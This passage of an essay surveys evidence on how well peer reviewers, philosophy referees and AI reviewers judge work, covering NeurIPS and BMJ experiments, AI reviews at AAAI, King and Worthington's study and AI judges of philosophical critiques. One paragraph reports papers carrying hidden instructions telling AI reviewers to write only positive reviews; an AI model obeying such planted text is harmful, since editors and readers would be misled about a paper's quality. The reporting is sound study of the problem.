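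In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions (166 papers in 2014 and 882 in 2021) to two independent committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates of conflicting decisions for both years.

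| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected by chance | 74% | 77% |

The chance figures can be calculated from the others. If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers at random, they will disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*). The reported rates imply that the committees accepted about 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, which gives the second row. A paper that one committee accepted at random would have a 74% chance of rejection by the other in 2014 and a 77% chance in 2021.

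The committees agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about a third in both years. They disagreed on about a quarter of submissions, but this figure understates the inconsistency because two committees that each reject most submissions will often agree by chance. An accepted paper would have had roughly an even chance of being accepted by a second committee.

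Some of this disagreement is probably harmless. If a conference has room for a quarter of its submissions and many papers near the cutoff are about equally good, either decision on those papers is defensible. But if each paper had one right decision, this much disagreement would mean that the committees were wrong about at least 12 or 13% of the papers on average.

### Errors planted in medical papers

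The British Medical Journal (BMJ) has planted errors in a paper to test whether its reviewers find them. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports mentioned an average of two of the eight. Some reviewers had to sign their reports and some did not know who had written the paper, but neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found.

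Ten years later Sara Schroter and colleagues, also working with the BMJ, tested whether training would help. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package, or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. Training made only a slight difference. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

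One reviewer detected 29% of the errors on average, but a journal that uses three would catch about 64% (1 − 0.71³) if they noticed errors independently. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed the most commonly found error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may also see no reason to list eight more. However, under 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed the biased assignment, so many of them seem to have let the papers through because they missed it. These averages count only errors found, not false alarms.

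### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI replaced no human reviewers and gave no scores or recommendations. Everyone could see which review was the AI's.

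The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating use of its models.

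A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. The AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six. Their lead was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three: dwelling on minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

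These are opinions from people who chose to answer and who knew which reviews came from an AI. They measure whether criticism seemed useful, which is related to but different from whether it was correct. Authors know their own papers best, but they have an interest in the outcome, and they favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-error test, which is better evidence. They had an AI model insert 783 faults, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single instruction to review the paper, and a judge model decided whether each review identified the fault.

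| Type of planted fault | Found with a single instruction | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The 63.9% is not directly comparable with the 29% that BMJ reviewers caught, because the faults and the field were different and nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers. AI models also planted the faults, looked for them and marked the results, so the test omits any kind of fault that such models don't generate. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable. Reviewing in stages found about 50% more errors than simply asking for a review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53.3% of the faults of that type, but some of those were left out of the final review.

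### Forty-five scientists rate the criticisms

Kim and colleagues studied how many of a reviewer's ordinary criticisms are right, which planted errors can't show. They had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, 73 from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* or its other sister journals. The work took 469 hours. The journals had published the original human reviews, and the researchers generated three more for each paper with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers saw the same version of each paper as the human reviewers had, along with any supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' own sites.

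A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. For criticisms with at least some significance, the scientist then judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, well supported and of the highest significance.

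| | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong in 14 to 18% of their criticisms, compared with about 8% for the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin. The comparison was demanding because the scientists chose the best human reviewer for each paper after reading all the reviews. They rated GPT-5.2's whole reviews at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases.

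However, the AI's instructions may have helped it by limiting it to its five most important points. The average human review made 8.8 points, some of them about typos. Comparing shares of good criticisms also leaves out how many there were. Over the whole study, 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's, and an author might reasonably prefer the longer list. But when Kim and colleagues later raised the limit to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4, the share of good criticisms did not fall, at least according to an AI judge.

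The ratings are only moderately reliable. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time. Kappa for correctness was 0.28, which is low partly because nearly all the criticisms were correct. The scientists also probably knew which reviews came from AI, since part of their task was to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones.

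The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper lacked the details needed to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the laboratory, CERN, keeps such details internal, and nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying that something was missing from a paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to doing so. The AI reviewers were better than people at tedious checks. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's mathematics with its code, which the scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long.

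Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's report on the same paper. If reviewers drew at random from a common pool of faults, each would find about a quarter of the pool, which is close to the share of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers found. This assumption is crude, since some faults are much easier to see than others. Low overlap is a reason to use several reviewers. It also means that two reviewers can disagree about a paper without either having made a mistake, because each has seen different faults.

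A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 81.8% of those were correct. But the AI reviewers often made the same criticisms as each other. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, and found that the two matched in 20.9% of pairs from two AIs, compared with 3.4% from two humans. The AI reviews were shorter and stuck to the main points, which explains part of this gap but probably not all of it. Three AI reviewers together still covered only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms, so they look like a poor replacement for a human panel, though adding one AI to the panel looks like a good idea.

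### King and Worthington's comparison

The most favourable result for AI so far is from October 2026. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) set out to compare AI reviews with better human reviews than tired volunteers write. They used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to write constructive reviews of draft papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study covered all 124 eligible papers and their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with instructions written for it and access to the web.

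The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. It read the human and AI reviews side by side, without the paper, and said which was better. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the judge chose the same review both times. The AI won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). (One of the paper's charts seems to give 134 of 134, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

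This measure mostly tracks how good a review looks, because a judge who hasn't seen the paper can tell whether a criticism is specific but not whether it is correct. GPT-5.5 also ranked the reviews separately in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and scored them from 0 to 10. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. These results have the same weakness, and because one judge produced them all from the same pairs of texts, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

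King and Worthington anticipated some of these problems. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that the AI kept its advantage when they compared only reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Length and polish therefore can't explain the result. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they also gave the judge the full paper, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. This is a better test because the judge could then check the criticisms, though it may not have checked them well.

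Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their study in which an AI applies the scientists' three tests. On criticisms that two scientists had rated, the AI models they tried agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Yet the AI judge passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, whereas the scientists had passed 60.0%. The AI judged newly generated reviews, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 29-point gap suggests that it was too generous to AI reviews.

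Three former journal editors also judged some of King and Worthington's reviews. Each compared ten pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI, and they preferred the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgements. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5's judgements merely reflect a bias toward text written by other AI models. But the editors had not read the papers either, so their judgements also measure how convincing the criticism was more than whether it was right.

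The closest measure of correct criticism is an audit that checked each review's claims against the paper and counted a claim as wrong if the paper contained evidence against it. The audit found claims wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI working without web access and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the humans. King and Worthington also found no invented sources in the AI reviews. Neither result shows whether a reviewer noticed the paper's worst flaw, which a planted-error test could have measured.

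King and Worthington's audit seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose best human reviewers were wrong less often than any of the AIs. Some of the difference probably comes from the audit's use of a newer AI model and its comparison with every reviewer instead of the best one for each paper. The studies also define errors differently. The complaint about the CERN paper would not count as an error in the audit, because nothing in the paper contradicts it. Recognising that the complaint is irrelevant requires knowledge of particle physics. Checking reviews against the paper's text catches misreadings but not bad judgement about what matters in a field, which Kim and colleagues' scientists found to be AI reviewers' greatest weakness.

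Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on further complaints that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an AI had drawn up the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The last seems the most damaging, for the reason just given. But Erz does not dispute that AI models review papers well, and uses them on drafts before showing them to colleagues. Turner accepts the result as evidence about helping authors improve a paper, but points out that it doesn't cover the decision to publish. King and Worthington also acknowledge this limit, and they did not measure whether either kind of review led to a better paper.

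King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons at individual journals, which gave mixed results. In the first, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The second used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors scored the reviews without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and on five of seven criteria they put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini ahead of the human reviewers. The *BMJ Open* result is a useful counterweight because it concerns the substance of the reviews rather than an overall impression. It doesn't refute King and Worthington's own result, because they used a later and probably stronger system.

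### Leniency and manipulation

An AI that writes good criticism may still give bad scores. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) used a detector to identify AI-assisted reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. The effect is small, but it could matter for papers near the acceptance threshold. Reviewers wrote these reports with the models of late 2023, but newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, quotes a benchmark from May 2026 in which AI ratings were still too favourable and too confident.

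This seems to conflict with the scientists' complaints in Kim and colleagues' study, where 46 comments said that the AI was too harsh or asked for work beyond the paper's scope. But both could be true, since a reviewer can list many faults, treat them all as equally serious, and then give a generous score because none of them seems decisive. AAAI's solution was not to ask the AI for a score, which leaves people to decide how much the faults matter.

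Manipulation of AI reviewers is hard to prevent. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding 17 draft papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. A year later, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reported that such tools were still easy to deceive. A journal can search for hidden text, but it is much harder to stop authors from revising a paper until an AI reviewer raises no more objections, whether or not the paper has improved.

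One of King and Worthington's proposals would make that routine. Journals would publish an official AI prompt, and authors would submit the resulting review with their paper and a letter about any remaining disagreements. In Turner's description, the editor would then get a second AI review using a prompt that the journal keeps secret, and bring in people for hard cases. The secret prompt should help against authors who have tailored a paper to the public one. It would help less if the same model wrote both reviews, because a paper that gets a good review from a model under one prompt will probably get one under another. The rapidPeer data can't be used to test this, because those authors wanted advice on a draft and had nothing to gain from fooling the reviewer.

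### Picking the papers that turn out well

Seven years after running the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence checked how often its papers had been cited. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. They also traced the rejected papers to where they were eventually published, and among these, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

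Medical journals look somewhat better. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, whether or not the journals had accepted them, and papers that editors rejected without review received fewer citations than papers they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had also rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because journals like these reject more than nine in ten submissions, and random selection would quite often have rejected all 14 too.

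Citations are a doubtful measure of a paper's quality because they depend on fashion, the number of people working in the field, and the fame of the journal. But they are one of the few outcomes independent of the original reviewers, and this evidence suggests that human reviewers predict them weakly.

There is much less evidence about AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite work in which AI models that compared papers in pairs identified the high-impact ones more accurately than averaged ratings did. A model may have learned from its training data which papers became famous if they are already a few years old, so predictions about new papers would be more convincing. In AAAI's survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact badly.

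## Philosophy: arguments tested by objections

A philosophy journal's reviewer, or referee, has only an argument to check, but the whole argument is on the page. A careful reader can find some kinds of fault in it without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, include a good example. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never prove that anyone ought to do anything. Suppose someone claims to refute them like this:

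1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A referee would first check whether the argument is valid, which it is, because the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. The referee would then look for a premise that assumes more than it seems to, and would find that premise 2 does. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her beliefs about what people ought to do, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that isn't a purely factual claim. It would be hasty to object that premise 1 already contains an "ought", because that premise is only about what she believes, and she could be wrong. Three raters scored both objections from 0 to 1. They gave the objection to premise 1 scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the objection to premise 2 scores of 0.95,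 1 and 1.

Referees also look for missing premises. Someone who argues that eating animals is fine because animals can't reason assumes, without saying so, that only beings who can reason matter morally. Once that premise is stated, an objector can offer newborn babies as a counterexample, since they can't reason either. Another common fault is equivocation, a change in a word's meaning partway through an argument. "Laws need a lawgiver, and nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver" seems to work only because "law" first means a rule that somebody made and then a regularity in nature.

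These checks cannot show that a conclusion is false, since people can argue badly for true conclusions. Nobody knows how reliably referees perform them, either. It would be fairly easy to test this by planting invalid steps and equivocations in philosophy papers, as the BMJ did with weaknesses in a medical paper, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Gettier's counterexample

The best-known success of this kind of checking is a three-page paper from 1963, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. He challenged a definition of knowledge, versions of which he found in the work of A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm. Under this definition, a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

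In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but he was right by luck, and most readers agree that he didn't know it. Gettier assumed only that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are then also justified in believing what they correctly deduce from it.

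Readers could judge this objection without a theory of knowledge or an opinion of Ayer's philosophy as a whole. They only had to decide whether Smith knew something, the sort of judgement people make every day. Gettier stipulated all the facts, so nobody could dispute them. Because the definition was supposed to cover every case, one exception was enough to refute it. Marro and colleagues' contest, in which a critic must supply something small and checkable, relies on the same asymmetry.

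The readers' verdict could have depended on their culture. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian and South Asian descent often thought people in cases like Gettier's had knowledge. Later studies mostly failed to reproduce this, and in 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues found that most people they asked in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agreed with Gettier.

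Philosophers have found it much harder to replace the definition than to refute it. An early proposal added that the belief must not rest on a false step, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job. In 1976 Alvin Goldman described a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fake ones. The driver's belief that it is a barn doesn't rest on a false step, but it is true partly by luck, so many philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Others disagree, and after more than sixty years philosophers still have no generally accepted definition.

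### The limit that disagreement sets

Philosophers often disagree on larger questions, which limits how many of them can be right. When their answers are incompatible, the share who are right can't exceed the share who hold the most popular answer. For example, if experts split 60 to 40 between two such answers, 60% are right if the majority is correct, 40% if the minority is correct, and none if both answers are wrong.

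David Bourget and David Chalmers collected such figures in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each of two rival views. The last column excludes the rest, who were undecided, preferred another view or rejected the question.

| Question | More popular view | Less popular view | Most who can be right |
|---|---|---|---|
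| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No, 42% | Yes, 38% | 52% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39% | Take one box, 31% | 56% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% | 62% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% | 70% |
| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% | 78% |

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the player to take both. At most 56% of the philosophers who chose an option chose correctly, which is little better than chance.

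These limits assume the answers can be taken at face value, but two philosophers who mean different things by "physical" could both be right, and some of the questions may have no right answer. Asking only specialists doesn't clearly help. In the first PhilPapers survey, from 2009, about 15% of philosophers favoured theism, compared with 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists may understand the arguments better, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject.

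Chalmers used the 2009 results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) to argue that philosophers are not collectively converging on the truth about the big questions, because they are not coming to agree on the answers. He contrasts this with mathematics, where people agree on the solutions to many of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900. Part of his explanation is that a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion almost always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much, so they go on disagreeing in a more sophisticated way.

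One reply is that agreement on the big questions is the wrong measure of progress. In *What Philosophers Know* (2009), Gary Gutting argues that philosophers have built up real knowledge of which arguments fail and which distinctions matter. Since Saul Kripke's lectures of 1970, for example, they have routinely distinguished whether a fact could have been otherwise from whether people can discover it without observation. Chalmers accepts that philosophers make this kind of progress, so the two positions are compatible. Together they suggest that a referee's objection to a particular step can be very valuable, and much more so than the referee's opinion on whether the paper's thesis is true. However, philosophers do not unanimously accept even the refutations. In the 2020 survey, about a quarter of respondents still accepted or leaned towards defining knowledge as justified true belief.

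### How the order of cases changes philosophers' judgements

Counterexamples depend on people's judgements about cases, so it matters whether those judgements are stable. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published an experiment with 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. Participants read pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order and rated how good or bad each action was. In one kind of pair, somebody can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it towards one person in one dilemma, and by pushing one person into its path in the other.

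People usually judge the push more harshly, but those who read about it first were more likely to judge the diversion just as harshly. Roughly three-quarters of the philosophers rated the two actions equally in that order, compared with just over half when the diversion came first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. Participants then said whether they accepted some general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases also changed the philosophers' answers to these questions, which suggests that some chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

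In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects of order and wording on philosophers' judgments. They required some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing each case. They also added a version of a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. More people choose the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, although the outcome is the same. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. Pausing to think, familiarity with the puzzles and self-reported expertise on the issues didn't reduce the effects.

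Order effects are a problem for arguments that depend on close comparisons between unusual cases. A second referee wouldn't help much, because every referee reads the cases in the order the author chose, which will tend to push them all the same way. Gettier's counterexample is probably safer, because in experiments with students published in 2010, Jennifer Wright found that order affected judgements about unclear cases much more than clear ones.

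### AI-written counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had AI models apply Gettier's method to 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model gave a counterexample to a simple definition, another copy revised the definition to fix the problem, and they repeated the process. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus judged the same 60.

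Some objections were easy to judge. Everyone accepted a counterexample to defining a game as something people do for fun. A stressed professional may hate every minute of a poker match, but poker is still a game. Another objection, which everyone rejected, challenged the idea that neighbours live close together. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside.

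Overall, the human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples and Opus accepted 60%. The published counts imply that an individual human rater agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections but only 47% of its acceptances, so its rejections were much more reliable.

However, the human raters are an unreliable standard. Pairs of them agreed on 57 to 78% of the items, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.38. Kappa between Opus and the human majority was higher, at 0.42, but a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't show that Opus is a better judge than a philosopher.

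Longer games didn't produce better definitions. Opus accepted 69% of its counterexamples to the original definitions, but only 17 to 30% of those from rounds six to ten. In longer games between three other models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that the models were often repairing faults that didn't exist, and rewriting sound work to answer a false objection can make it worse.

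### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

Cooper and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to measure whether people can judge philosophical criticism reliably. Their dataset contains 951 critiques, about half written by AI models, of short texts about ethics, decision theory, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Raters scored each critique on how central its target was, how far it refuted that target, whether its claims were true and how clear it was, then gave it an overall score. The researchers reason that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still recognise a serious objection to it, even though nobody can look up whether it is correct.

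In one test, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Their first scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a combined measure where 0 means identical ratings, and their final scores differed by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. Raters who held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely on how strong the critique was.

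Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of a text arguing that lack of money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critic compared a person born without legs with one whose legs the government had removed at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the first free to walk. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Most disagreements overall arose because the raters had understood the text or the critique differently.

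The agreement is encouraging, but most of these raters were colleagues on the project, and discussion can increase agreement without making judgments more accurate. Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. This is plausible and fits the PhilPapers results, but they didn't test it directly, since they didn't measure how well the same raters agreed about the conclusions.

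AI judges make some mistakes that a good referee would not. Claude Opus 4 gave the hasty objection about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 out of 1, on the grounds that premise 1 did contain an "ought". *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on the experts' ratings. The model improved mostly at recognising weak critiques, many of which were AI-written.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with a test of logical consistency and a set of questions on decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100 on the combined index, and they estimate the practical maximum at about 91. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score for the critiques alone is 100 times the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, and noise in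 the experts' ratings limits it to about 85. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a high score means that a model judges arguments much as she and a few colleagues do.

The consistency test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments. If a model assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone, it has made a mistake, whatever A and B are. But a model could pass every such test and still be wrong about important questions, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

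### Whole answers by AI

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports on a three-year study in which 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing who had written them. In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for a group of philosophy professors. By 2025, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 and the professors averaged 3.91. GPT-4.5 scored higher on all six criteria, including originality (3.8 against 3.6), although the raters still insisted in interviews that AI lacked originality.

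The raters may have been prejudiced in the interviews or given marks for polish. The comparison also favored the AI, since the participants earned only 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, and the professors had little reason to write their best work. Nobody challenged the answers before the raters scored them, so the scores, like those in King and Worthington's comparison of peer reviews, mostly show how good the work looks.

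AI models can also predict what philosophers believe. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated philosophers of science gave nearly the same average answers to 30 statements as real ones. That is useful for surveys, but a model that reproduces a profession's opinions also reproduces its disagreements, which limit its accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judged debates between AIs on moral and other contested questions, and it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. The judge may have had a fixed preference for that side, or that side may have had the better arguments, but nobody can tell which without ground truth.

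### Carlsmith and Wei Dai on judging philosophical work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether people could hand over to AI the research on making AI systems behave as intended. Some of this research produces predictions that experiments can test or proofs that formal methods can check. The rest, which he calls conceptual, depends on arguments, such as arguments about how AI systems more capable than today's might behave. This conceptual research is harder to evaluate because a mistaken argument may never lead to a failed experiment.

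Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first, then using its findings about training and understanding AI models to help with the conceptual part. He also points out that ordinary science involves a lot of conceptual thinking. For example, scientists have to decide what a measurement means, and further experiments help correct their mistakes. AI developers therefore have a commercial reason to train models to think well about concepts.

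In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attributes a more specific version of this idea to Carl Shulman. Developers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others on simple theories. They would test which did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask those systems about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog likes the plan but admits that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics, where the answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

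Both proposals assume that skill carries over from testable questions to untestable ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. Stronger models are generally better at judging arguments, and scores on Cooper and colleagues' index have risen steadily since late 2024. But in 2025 the same researchers found that letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. They suspect that developers train models to reason this way mainly on mathematics and code, and that the ability doesn't transfer well. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index. If the experts share a blind spot, none of these scores would reveal it.

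Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, has a more basic worry. In posts such as *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai argues that philosophers tackle confusing problems with methods nobody understands well. Nobody can explain what makes philosophical reasoning correct in the way mathematicians can explain what makes a proof correct, so it is hard to know whether an AI trained on human philosophy has learned to reason well or only to sound as if it does.

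Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. People can also usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could therefore assess AI systems that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, those systems could assess slightly better ones, and so on.

Gettier's paper supports part of this answer. His objection worked even though his readers had no theory of why their verdict on Smith should count as evidence. But the lack of a theory matters more when people's judgement goes wrong without their noticing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to compare groups of philosophers to find the effect of order, and they could call it an error because everyone agrees that order shouldn't matter. Nobody can run a similar experiment on whether philosophers trust intuition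 too much, because philosophers don't agree on how much trust is right. Nobody has measured whether a chain of AI judges would get closer to the truth about ethics. Researchers could check whether each judge agreed with the one before it, but the judges might all agree because they had inherited the tastes of the philosophers who started the chain.

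## Intelligence analysis: devil's advocates and red teams

Intelligence analysts often find out whether they were right, but usually too late to change the decisions based on their work. A government that fears an attack has to decide whether to call up its reservists before it knows what the other side intends. Satellite photographs can show where the tanks are but not what the enemy's leaders want to do with them, and the leaders may not have decided yet.

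Even afterwards, one outcome is weak evidence of an estimate's quality. In the spring of 1973 Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the preparations may have deterred Egypt. If an attack does come, that doesn't prove that an analyst who gave it a 10% chance was wrong. Judging whether an analyst's probabilities are accurate takes a long run of estimates.

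### A devil's advocate after the 1973 war

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies jointly reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. The agencies had known that both armies were massing troops, but attributed this to Egyptian exercises and Syrian fears of an Israeli attack. William Colby, who had just become head of US intelligence, told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies needed some automatic way to challenge their own consensus.

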